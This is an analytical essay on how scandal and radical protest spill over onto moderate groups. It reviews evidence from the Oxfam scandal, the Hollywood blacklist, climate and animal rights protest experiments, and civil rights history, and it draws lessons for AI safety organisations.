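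Asking people whether the scandal has made them less likely to give to charity probably overstates the damage. The question reminds them of the scandal and invites them to react, so saying "I'll give less" becomes a way to condemn what happened. Halmburger and colleagues suspected something similar when their participants rated politicians in general lower. Respondents also don't have to act on their answer, and people who never donated can say they'll give less. Even sincere donors have to predict how they will behave months later, when the story will have left the news.

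Devpolicy, an Australian blog on aid policy, could measure the effect better because it happened to have a survey from just before the scandal. In late 2017, it had paid for a survey question asking a broadly representative sample of more than 1,000 Australians to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted Australian aid charities to do the right thing. In March 2018, just after the height of the scandal, the same polling firm asked 500 people the same question. If the scandal had damaged trust, the second group's ratings would be lower, so people didn't have to judge for themselves how it had affected them.

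They were a fifth of a point lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Research published in 2017 suggested that trust in Australian charities was, if anything, already falling slowly, so the scandal is unlikely to have interrupted a rise. That earlier decline could even account for part of the difference.

Australians who had heard of the scandal might not have thought of Oxfam when asked about "charities that do aid work". To test this, Devpolicy asked another 500 randomly chosen people a version of the question that gave three examples of aid charities, including Oxfam. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the 500 who saw no examples.

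The survey rules out a collapse in trust, but a statistically insignificant difference still leaves room for a modest decline. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a reasonable guess for this kind of scale, samples of 1,000 and 500 would give a margin of error of about 0.27 points either way. The true change could then be anything from a tiny rise to a fall of nearly half a point. The 2017 answers did differ significantly from the 2018 answers to the question that named Oxfam. Both the date and the wording had changed, though, so it is hard to say what caused that difference.

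The study also tested a fairly distant spillover, because no Australian charity was involved in Haiti. British charities that shared Oxfam's donors and government funders may well have fared worse. Trust is also only a rough guide to donations, since people who think slightly less of charities may keep up a monthly payment for years, and people who still trust them may cancel because money is short.

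### Gatekeepers who fear blame

An organisation can lose work or money even when the public hasn't turned against it, because gatekeepers often decide who gets hired or funded. These are employers, funders, sponsors or officials who decide on behalf of others and may be blamed for the choice. The best evidence is again from Hollywood, this time about people whom anti-communists had accused directly.

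The accusations that Tan and Wang studied carried no legal penalty, and studios were free to ignore them. Yet between 1950 and 1954, accused actors appeared in about one fewer film or television title a year than similar costars. The average actor in the sample appeared in about one title a year. If audiences were refusing to watch the accused actors, films with accused people in them should have earned less.

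To test this, Tan and Wang used *Red Channels*, a pamphlet published on 22 June 1950 that named 151 people in broadcasting as communists or sympathisers. They looked at films released within six weeks before or after that date. Making a film took about eight weeks on average, so studios had little chance to recast these films once the names were out. Weekly figures from cinemas in 26 large American cities showed no fall in takings or ticket prices for films involving people named in the pamphlet.

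Audiences mostly didn't know who the accused were. In a poll for film producers, 85% could not identify any witness who had refused to cooperate with the congressional committee investigating Hollywood. After the actress Jean Muir lost her part in the television series *The Aldrich Family* over an accusation, the show's sponsor, General Foods, commissioned another poll. Fewer than 40% of people had heard of Muir, and fewer than 3% of those who had could connect her case with General Foods.

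Gatekeepers excluded people for fear of what might happen if they didn't. Martin Gang, a lawyer of the time, described how this worked in film. Certain organisations announced that they would picket any cinema showing a film with a listed person in it. Banks expected pickets to reduce takings and refused to lend money for such films. Studios needed the loans, so they could not hire anyone on the lists. This could happen even if nobody involved believed that the actor was a communist. Charles Martin, a television producer, called the policy "preventive medicine" and said, "We quarantine everybody in the book."

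Almost all the lost work was in television, which depended on advertisers who didn't want to offend anyone. Film studios could sometimes profit from controversy, because a film that offends some people may attract others. An ordinary boycott by viewers should have hurt films too.

The gatekeepers' caution may have been reasonable. There was some picketing, and from 1951 a grocer named Laurence Johnson threatened to boycott the products of companies that sponsored programmes with accused performers. A few weeks of normal ticket sales can't show how a determined campaign would have affected a studio that kept hiring the accused for years.

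This evidence is about the accused, but applying it to their former co-workers requires only a small inference. If most of the public couldn't name the accused, hardly anyone outside the industry could have known which other actors had once been in a film with them. People inside the industry could have known, and they did the hiring. Savers in Sweden, by contrast, could each move their own money without relying on anyone else to act.

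Funders are blamed more for a grant that draws bad press than for passing over a better group, so even a small risk of bad press can decide who gets the money. In an invented case, a foundation officer is choosing between two $1 million grants. The officer thinks the first group would do 5% more good, worth $50,000, but it once shared an office with people who are now in disgrace. Funding it carries a 1% chance of a hostile news story, which the officer would pay $6 million to avoid. The expected cost of the story is therefore $60,000, more than the $50,000 benefit, so the grant goes to the other group. This can happen even if the officer is certain that the first group is innocent. If the public would not have cared about the story, the officer will never find out, because the grant was never made.

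Many AI safety organisations depend on a few foundations, employers and government offices. If these institutions become cautious about being linked to a scandal, the organisations are more vulnerable than a campaign with thousands of small donors. A legislator's aide might find a researcher honest and persuasive but still leave them off a witness list, and opinion polls would not measure this effect.

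## How radical groups change support for moderate ones

When protesters block a motorway or throw stones, the public's reaction can also affect other groups that campaign for the same cause. Those groups may suffer, as the co-workers of blacklisted writers did, or they may benefit, because someone who dislikes the protest may warm to a group that wants similar things and behaves better. Researchers have tested this mostly on climate and animal rights groups, and none of their experiments concerned AI.

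The harm would be a case of assimilation and the benefit a case of contrast. Both predictions assume that most people dislike the radicals.

Historical records can't easily show whether radical groups more often raise or lower support for moderate ones, because a moderate group's success may lead to radical tactics rather than result from them. Simpson and colleagues point out that activists may turn to extreme tactics as a last resort when a moderate group is winning a growing share of public attention and support. Someone looking back would find radicals and successful moderates in the same movement and might wrongly credit the radicals, a mistake that experiments avoid.

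### Extreme tactics and extreme demands

Simpson and colleagues ran their first experiment on 1,116 Americans, a balanced mix of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Participants first read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms and lower meat consumption, or an end to all use of animal products. The researchers varied the group's tactics separately. In some versions, its members held marches and teach-ins. In others, they blocked traffic and doused streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails, and some advocated violence against farmers.

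Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations with singing and speeches. Support for this moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about extreme tactics, and 5.01 among those who had read about peaceful ones. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, was about climate groups. The extreme activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate climate group averaged 73 out of 100 among people who had read about the extreme tactics, and 69 among those who had read about peaceful ones.

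Both gains are small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.14. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A gain of 0.14 would move a person from the exact middle of the sample to above about 56% of it. The radicals' tactics reduced their own support by far more than they raised support for the moderates. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group averaged 3.94 when it was peaceful and 2.99 when it was not.

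Extreme demands did not help the moderates in the same way. Some participants read that the climate group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, while others read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years. The more extreme demand made the group less popular but had no detectable effect on support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges activists more by their actions than by their stated goals.

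In the animal rights experiment, however, nearly all the moderates' gain came when the group with extreme tactics had modest demands (5.32 against 4.90). When that group also wanted to end all use of animals, its tactics had almost no effect on support for the moderates (5.17 against 5.12). The difference between those two results was just short of statistical significance and did not recur in the climate experiment, so it may be chance. But radical groups often combine extreme tactics with extreme demands, so the difference would matter if it were real.

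The extra support seems to have come from a change in how people saw the moderates. After reading about extreme tactics, participants rated the moderate group's own tactics as less radical and felt they had more in common with it. The researchers measured these perceptions but did not manipulate them, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it. In the climate experiment, the remaining effect of the extreme tactics on support was negative once the researchers adjusted for how popular participants thought the moderates were with other people. Some assimilation, or guilt by association, may therefore have been present but outweighed.

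### How reliable the gain for moderates is

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) independently tested the same idea and also examined how the comparison affects the radicals. Participants read a fake newspaper article about two peaceful protest groups, two violent ones, or one of each. A group's description stayed the same whichever group it was paired with, so any difference in support for it came from the pairing.

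The first study involved 485 people in Britain and an invented dispute over a university's cuts to sustainable catering. The violent group harassed people who ignored its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. The second study involved 455 Americans and a campaign against fracking, in which the violent group rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and wrecked equipment. Support meant willingness to join the group's protests, give it money or share its posts, rated on a scale from 1 to 7.

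| Group that participants rated | Support when the other group behaved similarly | Support when the other group behaved differently | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful group, British study | 3.36 | 4.12 | 0.50 |
| Violent group, British study | 2.07 | 1.86 | 0.19 (could be chance) |
| Peaceful group, American study | 3.56 | 3.83 | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| Violent group, American study | 2.70 | 1.91 | 0.54 |

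All four differences fit a contrast effect, but in Britain it mainly helped the moderates and in America it mainly hurt the radicals. Dasch and colleagues suggest this may be because the American article mentioned that the two groups had once been a single movement and had split over tactics, while the British article gave them no shared past. Readers may give moderates less credit for being different if they used to belong to the same organisation as the rioters. The studies also differed in country, cause and type of violence, so this explanation is only a guess. The moderates did gain significantly among Americans who were sympathetic to environmental causes, but gained nothing among unsympathetic ones.

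The large British gain may not be reliable. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated that study with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the moderates (d = 0.03). Because the sample was small, the margin of error is about 0.35 either way, so the result casts doubt on an effect of 0.50 but is compatible with the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a much larger experiment, with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a comparison group. Here too, reading about the extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. With so many participants, a gain as large as the one in the American experiments should have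 been easy to detect, although the designs may have differed in important ways.

*They're going too far* describes an experiment in Austria with 1,407 adults who were not activists. Radicals increased support for a moderate climate group when the group distanced itself from their actions, but not when it endorsed them. People saw the group that distanced itself as less radical and identified with it more. Moderates don't always have to condemn radicals to benefit, though, since those in Simpson's experiments gained support without saying anything about the radicals.

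### Friends of the Earth after a motorway blockade

People learn about a real protest over time, from newspapers and friends, rather than from a single paragraph in a survey. Just Stop Oil, a British group demanding an end to new oil and gas licences, blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) used surveys from just before and just after the blockade to test whether it changed support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group.

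Social Change Lab, the research group that ran the surveys, knew the dates in advance. The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample on 4 November and the same people again from 14 November, and 1,415 answered both times. The share who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. More tellingly, people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased also tended to support and identify with Friends of the Earth more than before.

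The link was weak. For each extra point of awareness, support for Friends of the Earth rose by an estimated 0.09 points. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points during the campaign, so at face value the added publicity accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support that the surveys recorded.

Even that small gain may have had another cause. COP27, a United Nations climate summit, ran from 6 to 18 November and put climate change in the news throughout the blockade. Someone who followed the summit closely might have read more about Just Stop Oil and also come to like Friends of the Earth better. Social Change Lab replies that a general surge of interest in climate should also have linked awareness of Just Stop Oil with support for climate policy. It found no such link, only a slightly negative association that could easily be due to chance. This makes the summit a less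 likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. People more interested in campaign groups could also have learned more about both organisations.

The survey may also have created some of the contrast by asking about the two groups one after the other. Afterwards, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, a figure that Social Change Lab itself thinks is too high. Some people evidently overstate what they know, and those who want to appear well informed might claim both to know Just Stop Oil and to approve of Friends of the Earth.

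### The activist's dilemma

Moderate groups can gain supporters while the movement as a whole loses them. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff studied support for movements whose protesters use extreme tactics, meaning ones that people see as highly disruptive, harmful to others, or both. Such tactics attract publicity and can pressure institutions, but they also make the movement less popular.

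Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the researchers tested this in six experiments, on causes that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. After learning of extreme protests, participants identified less with a movement and supported it less. They also became less supportive of its central cause, largely regardless of their politics or their earlier views on the issue. Feinberg and Willer also worked on the 2022 experiments with Simpson. The radicals lost support in those experiments too, but moderates gained it and support for the wider cause did not fall.

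In the French experiment, participants who read about extreme protests were less supportive of the activists and of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and less willing to join the climate movement. These effects were larger when the protests were more extreme.

Other recent experiments found that the public can dislike protesters without turning against their demands. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, showed 1,698 people in Germany a fictional news report of a climate protest at the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park, and in another they blocked the street beside it. Approval of the action averaged 8.0 on a scale from 1 to 11 for the park and 5.9 for the blockade. Approval was no higher (5.6) in a third version, in which an angry driver attacked the protesters. Support for the protesters' demands was about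 the same in all three versions, as were feelings about Fridays for Future, a moderate climate group.

The participants were volunteers who leaned left, and two-thirds were men. Many had probably made up their minds about climate protesters long before the study. Among those who read about the protest in the park, 23% later said the activists had blocked a street. If people imagine a blockade when there wasn't one, a single news report can do little to change their view of the movement.

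Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes similar results from 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme protests could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that these protests reduced support for the wider movement or for action on climate change. The researchers thought such protests might motivate some people to act.

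Invented news reports may not resemble what people actually read. For *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt and a collaborator therefore collected every mainstream British news article on a disruptive environmental protest from the two years to October 2025. They picked 100 articles at random, with widely read ones more likely to be chosen, and showed each to about 26 people. They then compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read none of them.

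The preliminary results are mixed. Support for three environmental policies was 3 points higher among readers, from a baseline of 47%, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists was 5 points lower, from 54%. Readers were also 13 points more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems, though any article about the environment would bring it to mind. Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably change.

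Vandeweerdt and a collaborator lean towards thinking the protests did more good than harm, because policy support matters more directly than whether people call themselves environmentalists. Of the twelve colleagues in the field they asked, six leaned the same way, one thought the loss of environmentalist identity mattered more, and five thought it was too uncertain to say. People who said they weren't environmentalists just after reading about someone gluing themselves to a road may also have meant only that they weren't that kind of environmentalist. It is unclear whether the effects of one article fade within days or accumulate over years of coverage.

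Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign seems to have done little damage to its cause. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) combined opinion surveys with an analysis of press coverage. It found that the group had not increased support for fossil fuel exploration or reduced concern about climate change, and that it had forced politicians to talk about new oil and gas licences. The group's effect on support for the climate movement was less clear.

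### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once the outcomes are separated.

| Study | Support for the radicals or their protest | Support for a moderate group | Support for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, United States | Fell | Rose slightly | No clear change |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | Fell | Rose | Not tested |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | Fell | Rose only among sympathisers | Not tested |
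| Ostarek and colleagues, Britain | Not tested | Rose slightly | No clear change |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, France | Fell | Did not rise | Fell |
| Joly and colleagues, Germany | Fell | No clear change | No clear change |
| Vandeweerdt, Britain | Not tested | Not tested | Rose slightly |

Support for the radicals or their protest fell in every study that measured it. Results for the moderates and the cause are mixed, and most of the effects are small. The French result deserves particular weight because its sample was large and of high quality, but it doesn't settle the question, since experiments in Germany and Britain found no loss of support for the cause.

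Moderates are more likely to gain when people can easily tell them apart from the radicals. That would explain the Austrian result, and perhaps the weaker gain for American moderates who had once belonged to the same movement as the rioters. It also gives opponents a reason to blur the difference. Simpson and colleagues expect the moderates' gain to shrink, and say it could become a loss, if critics persuade the public that the two factions are one. In Britain, Berglund and colleagues noticed the government and right-leaning newspapers trying to connect Just Stop Oil with the Labour Party, although Labour was not a protest group.

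Social Change Lab suggests that moderates may benefit most in large movements, such as the climate movement, where people can easily tell the factions apart. Most people know far less about AI campaigners, and many may not realise that PauseAI and Stop AI are different organisations. The climate results could therefore overstate the benefit to moderate AI groups.

People also need to have the moderate group in mind when they read about the radical one. In Simpson's experiments they read about both within minutes. As Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) point out in *Do Words Matter?*, newspaper readers often come across a single protest with no moderate group to compare it with. They gave 1,907 people in Britain one report about climate activists, then let them donate money they had just earned to a climate charity. People who read a hostile report gave slightly less than those who read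 a neutral one, but the difference could be due to chance. Among those who read neutral reports, an exploratory analysis linked extreme tactics with lower donations only indirectly, through people's judgements of how acceptable and effective the tactics were. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of donations.

Real news coverage of radical groups is often hostile. Berglund and colleagues found that, over two years, 32% of the *Daily Mail* articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil used the word "eco-zealots". Most of the experiments used neutral descriptions, which may have made it easier for participants to judge each group separately.

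The effect also depends partly on the severity of the act. Losses in the French experiment grew as the protests became more extreme. After Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, Social Change Lab found no harm to support for climate policy, and it speculates that this was because the depot protests disrupted the public less than the M25 blockade did. Yet moderates gained support in experiments with thrown stones and an injured guard, but not in a German experiment with a blocked street. None of these studies tested an attempt to kill someone, so findings about roadblocks may not apply to an attack such as the one on Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

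### Why a fraud is not a radical flank

Haines, who was the first to study radical flank effects systematically, writes in *Radical Flank Effects* that a group counts as radical or moderate depending on how legitimate outsiders find its aims, rhetoric and tactics. Few people would call stealing customers' money legitimate, so a fraudster in a movement might seem to count as its radical flank.

But fraud is not a way of pressing a demand. A peaceful march against fossil fuels looks restrained to someone who has read about activists throwing stones at oil workers' cars. Learning that a donor to AI safety stole money doesn't show a reader a more extreme position on AI or a more extreme way to campaign, so it gives them no reason to find a proposal for safety testing more moderate.

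A fraud can still make others look more honest by comparison, as the Barschel affair seemed to do for well-known politicians who were not involved in it. An unfamiliar charity that had accepted a disgraced donor's money would be unlikely to benefit in the same way.

Moderates also find it harder to distance themselves from a fraudster than from a radical group. Stop AI protests openly under its own name, and PauseAI can forbid its members to break the law before anyone does so. Fraud works only while it stays hidden, so honest colleagues may have praised the culprit and taken his money in good faith. If they condemn him afterwards, critics can ask why they didn't notice sooner. The moderates in the Austrian experiment had no such history with the radicals.

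Fraud also doesn't bring a movement's cause the publicity that partly makes up for an unpopular protest. Articles about roadblocks made British readers more likely to name the environment as a major problem and slightly more supportive of environmental policies. Articles about a fraud are mostly about the money and the victims, so they don't necessarily make AI risk seem more urgent.

The distinction is less clear if the public believes that someone stole to fund the movement's causes, because the theft then looks more like a radical tactic, an extreme means to a shared end. Even so, the experiments on radical flanks tested only tactics that activists used in open protest. Research on betrayed trust and on the colleagues of disgraced scientists is a closer match for fraud.

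## Money, allies and laws after scandal and violence in earlier movements

Records from the American civil rights and animal protection movements show how donors, voters, legislators and allies reacted to scandal and violence over months or years. None of these cases involves AI. The riots and scandals did not happen at random, so the reactions in each case have more than one possible explanation.

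### Donations to moderate and radical civil rights groups

Haines argued in 1984, and at greater length in a 1988 book, that black radicals brought money to moderate civil rights groups, contrary to the popular view that radicals had done the movement more harm than good. Morgan reviewed the book and its evidence in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990). Haines ranked seven organisations from moderate to radical, with the National Urban League at the moderate end and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) at the radical end. He then tracked their outside income, including government money and gifts from individuals, churches, unions, foundations and companies.

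The civil rights movement's total outside income grew dramatically during the 1960s. Moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957 onwards, but the more radical CORE and SNCC generally received less after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had made white funders more willing to support groups such as the NAACP, which many people had once considered radical too.

Donors who disliked the radicals' new direction may have moved their money from SNCC to the NAACP. That would have helped the moderates without bringing the movement any new money. It can't be the whole explanation, because total outside income grew so much, but that growth could have had causes unrelated to radicals. Television showed police beating peaceful marchers, which may have prompted viewers to give. Government money counted as outside income, and federal spending on poverty grew after 1964. The timing also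 fits Haines's explanation poorly, since the moderates' income began to rise three years before SNCC existed.

The figures also have large gaps. According to Morgan, 46% of the outside income is estimated or missing. The seven organisations don't include the Nation of Islam or the Black Panthers, though Haines argued that both played an important part in frightening white Americans into supporting the moderates. Yearly totals this incomplete can show that moderates prospered while radicals were active, but not why. Letters from donors explaining their gifts, or a jump in income in the weeks after a riot, would be better evidence.

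More money can also change what a group does. *The Price of Civil Rights* attributes a major shift in the NAACP's agenda in the early twentieth century to the Garland Fund, then its biggest funder. If frightened donors turn to moderates, they may expect a say in what the moderates campaign for.

Haines made a similar argument about laws. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both met demands that moderate groups had long made. He argued that officials chose the moderates' demands because the alternative was worse. Olzak and Ryo's *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* offers some support, finding that the movement was more likely to get the policies it wanted when its organisations used a wider variety of tactics. But they also found more variety where the movement had more organisations,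 resources and protests, any of which might bring success by itself.

Most of the decade's riots came after those two laws. The Watts riot in Los Angeles began five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act. Fear of future violence could still have influenced Congress, but SNCC and CORE were then best known for sit-ins and other peaceful defiance. Haines's radicals therefore include many people whose tactics other researchers would call nonviolent.

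### Protest and the votes of white Americans

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied black-led protests and the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, separating protests by whether the protesters themselves used violence. A county counted as exposed if a protest with at least ten participants (or, in a second set of records, at least ten arrests) took place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. Wasow compared each county with itself over time, which removes the influence of local characteristics that stayed the same. He repeated the analysis for counties that were at least 90% white, where the county's vote is a good guide to how white people voted.

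| Protests near a county | Method | Estimated change in the Democratic share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent, 1964–72 elections | Same counties over time | Up 1.6 to 2.5 points |
| Violent, 1964–72 elections | Same counties over time | Down 2.2 to 5.4 points |
| Violent, April 1968 | Comparison of similar counties | Down 1.6 to 1.8 points |
| Violent, April 1968 | Rainfall | Down 5.6 to 7.9 points |

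By 1968 the Democrats were the party of civil rights, and their presidential candidate, Hubert Humphrey, had been the lead author of the Civil Rights Act. If Wasow is right, white voters punished Humphrey for riots he neither started nor supported, which is stigma spillover from a movement to its political allies.

Wasow thinks news coverage explains much of why peaceful and violent protests had different effects. In a sample of 3,213 newspaper articles, terms such as "civil rights" appeared much more often in reports on peaceful protests, even when police had attacked the protesters. When protesters were violent, reporters wrote more about police and disorder, whether or not the police had shown restraint. Public concern followed a similar pattern. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963,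 during a wave of largely peaceful protest. In August 1967, after a summer of riots, about 41% named crime, riots and related problems.

### Rain as a source of chance

Places that had riots differed from places that did not in ways that could have affected votes. Wasow used rainfall to try to get around this problem. In April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, 137 violent protests broke out, about 95% of them within a week. People are less likely to gather in the rain, so the weather that week partly determined which counties were near a riot. If rain affected the November vote only by preventing riots, comparing wet and dry counties would be close to running an experiment.

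Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of dry counties but only 40% of wet ones were near a riot, and that the wet counties voted 1.2 points more Democratic. Rain lowered the chance of being near a riot by 0.2, so the estimated effect of a riot is 1.2 ÷ 0.2, or a loss of 6 points for Democrats. If 0.5 of those 1.2 points had nothing to do with riots, the correct answer would be 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or a loss of 3.5 points. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error by five, so even a weak link between rain and votes that doesn't involve riots can distort the estimate.

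Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to the weather, each a possible route of this kind. Mellon calculates that many of these links are strong enough to overturn existing results. This criticism applies to every study that uses rain or other weather in this way. One wet week in April is unlikely to change many votes in November directly. Geography is a bigger worry, because a storm covers a whole region at once, and places within a region also shift politically together. In simulations, *Spurious Weather Effects* found that such patterns could lead standard tests to report nonexistent effects in up to 99% of cases.

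Wasow partly answers this by checking rain at other times. Rain in April before the assassination had no clear relationship with the vote, and neither did rain later in the month, when there were few riots. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but they cover only two short periods. Rain also predicted the riots well enough to pass the usual statistical test. Still, the rainfall estimates are three to five times as large as those from the ordinary comparison, which could mean that rain is also linked to something else that affected the vote.

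The ordinary comparison also has a weakness, since it depends on adjusting for the right differences between counties. Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did Local Civil Rights Protest Liberalize Whites' Racial Attitudes?*, point out that an earlier county study of civil rights protest left out college education, which predicts both protest and racial attitudes. Wasow adjusted for the share of adults who had finished high school, but not for college education. This omission matters less when he compares counties with themselves over time, because education levels change slowly.

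All the methods suggest that violent protest reduced the Democratic vote, but the size of the loss is much less certain. Wasow also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April riots, giving Humphrey about two extra points in each affected county, and Humphrey won about 75% of the time. But the simulation assumes that the two-point effect is real, so the 75% figure leaves out most of the uncertainty about that effect.

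Riots don't always push voters in the same direction. In *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?*, Enos, Kaufman and Sands compared votes on local policy before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, whose timing was unrelated to the primary election that followed. They found a liberal shift on some education measures. In Wasow's summary of their work, the shift came from voters the riot had mobilised. Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s are hard to compare with today because racial tension was near its peak and the destruction was far greater. A critic in Current Affairs (2020) accepted Wasow's finding but thought he had asked the wrong question about protest.

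Wasow's results come from a period with more than 750 violent protests, and he says a smaller number might have had a different effect or none. An attack by one person who fears AI is very different from a national wave of riots. Angry voters would also have no obvious party to punish, because AI safety has supporters among both Democrats and Republicans.

### A terrorism law after the Huntingdon campaign

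Legislators can respond to a radical flank with laws that also apply to the rest of the movement. Huntingdon Life Sciences was a British company that tested products on about 75,000 animals a year. From 1999, a campaign called Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) tried to close it, partly by pressuring the banks, insurers and other companies it depended on. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing on the *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2006), Brent McIntosh of the Justice Department said that SHAC had posted employees' home telephone numbers and the names of their children's schools online. He also accused the campaign of encouraging bomb threats and the firebombing of homes and cars.

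A 1992 law already banned damaging animal businesses, but it did not clearly cover attacks on companies that merely dealt with them. The *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2006) extended protection to anyone with "a connection to, relationship with, or transactions with" an animal enterprise. That wording closely matches SHAC's method of attacking business partners, which is stronger evidence than timing alone that the campaign led to the law. Sponsors gave the same reason in the House debate (Congressional Record, 2006). They said extremists had committed more than 1,100 acts of terrorism since 1990 and caused over $120 million in damage, a total that included attacks by a radical environmental group.

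SHAC was probably not the only reason for the law. A federal jury had convicted six SHAC members in March 2006, so prosecutors could already act against the group without it. The fur trade, the biotechnology industry and medical researchers submitted statements to the hearing. Many of these businesses also faced peaceful campaigns that they would have liked to weaken, though the attacks gave them a much better argument for the law.

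The Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage an animal enterprise's property, or to make someone reasonably fear death or serious injury through a series of threats or similar acts. Sentences range from a year in prison, if the damage is no more than $10,000 and nobody has reason to fear serious harm, to life if someone dies. The damage includes lost profits, except losses from a lawful boycott. The Act also protects peaceful picketing and other expression covered by the First Amendment.

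Lawful groups, including the Humane Society of the United States and the Natural Resources Defense Council, still opposed the bill, according to Democracy Now!'s *House Passes the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2006). That report also described the bill as making nonviolent protest a felony if it cost a business money, which overstates the text. The Act's effect on peaceful civil disobedience is less clear, because the First Amendment does not protect a sit-in on private property, and a sit-in can stop a business from trading. Representative Bobby Scott assured the House that people who blocked a delivery truck should not face heavier penalties for the lost business than other protesters, but the Act does not include his assurance.

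Five activists challenged the law in 2011, saying that fear of prosecution had made them hold back from lawful protest. The New York City Bar Association's *Amicus Brief* (2013) supported them and argued that the word "terrorism" was enough to discourage protected speech. The activists lost because the courts found their fear too speculative, since no one had prosecuted them or threatened to, according to Justia's *Blum v. Holder* (2014). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left open whether the law violated the activists' free speech. However, a federal judge in California had rejected a general free speech challenge to the law in 2009, in a ruling that Georgetown Law reproduces.

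It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that the law burdened lawful advocates. *Update on CCR's Animal Enterprise Terrorism Case* says that it "cast a chill" over the movement, but the Center for Constitutional Rights was representing those advocates in court. Court records don't show who stayed home out of fear. Researchers could check whether peaceful animal rights protests fell after 2006 relative to, say, environmental ones, though SHAC's reputation might have caused such a drop even without the law.

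Restrictions on animal rights protest have also continued long after SHAC closed in 2014. In February 2026 the British government classed animal testing sites as key national infrastructure, so protesters who "interfere" with them face up to a year in prison. Bates Wells, a law firm advising campaigners who oppose the rules, complains that the government has not defined interference.

### Bayard Rustin in 1960 and 1963

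Leaders often have to decide whether to keep an accused colleague before they know how the public will react. Civil rights leaders twice had to make this decision about Bayard Rustin, a pacifist and one of the movement's best organisers. He was gay, had belonged to the Young Communist League in his youth, and had served jail time after police in California caught him having sex with men in 1953.

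In 1960 Rustin was helping to plan a protest at the Democratic Party's convention. Adam Clayton Powell, a black congressman from Harlem, wanted to stop it and threatened to tell the press, falsely, that Rustin and King were having an affair. Rustin offered to resign, hoping that King would refuse, but King accepted. The writer James Baldwin said the following year that King had lost moral credit with young people by doing so.

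Three years later A. Philip Randolph, a veteran labour leader, wanted Rustin to run the March on Washington, but Roy Wilkins of the NAACP feared that opponents would use Rustin's past against it. They agreed to make Randolph director and Rustin his deputy, though Rustin did most of the organising. On 13 August 1963, about two weeks before the march, Senator Strom Thurmond denounced Rustin in the Senate as a communist, a draft dodger and a homosexual. Randolph publicly defended Rustin on behalf of the march's leaders, and about 250,000 people attended the march.

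The two situations differed in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show that standing by a colleague works better than dropping him. Powell's rumour was still secret in 1960 and concerned King himself, so letting Rustin go might keep it out of the newspapers. Thurmond had already made his accusations public, and dropping Rustin could not undo that. Thurmond was also a well-known segregationist, so the march's supporters could easily dismiss his attack. Finally, the leaders could hardly replace their chief organiser two weeks before the event. It is unclear whether the march would have been as large or as orderly without him.

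### The pressure to drop O'Dell and Levison

That same summer King gave up another colleague, Jack O'Dell, a former communist who raised money for King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference. Stanley Levison, a white lawyer and businessman from New York, was one of King's closest advisers and had once helped with the Communist Party's finances. In June 1963 President Kennedy urged King in the White House garden to break with both men. Kennedy was about to fight for a civil rights bill, and warned that opponents could use the two men to bring down both King and the administration.

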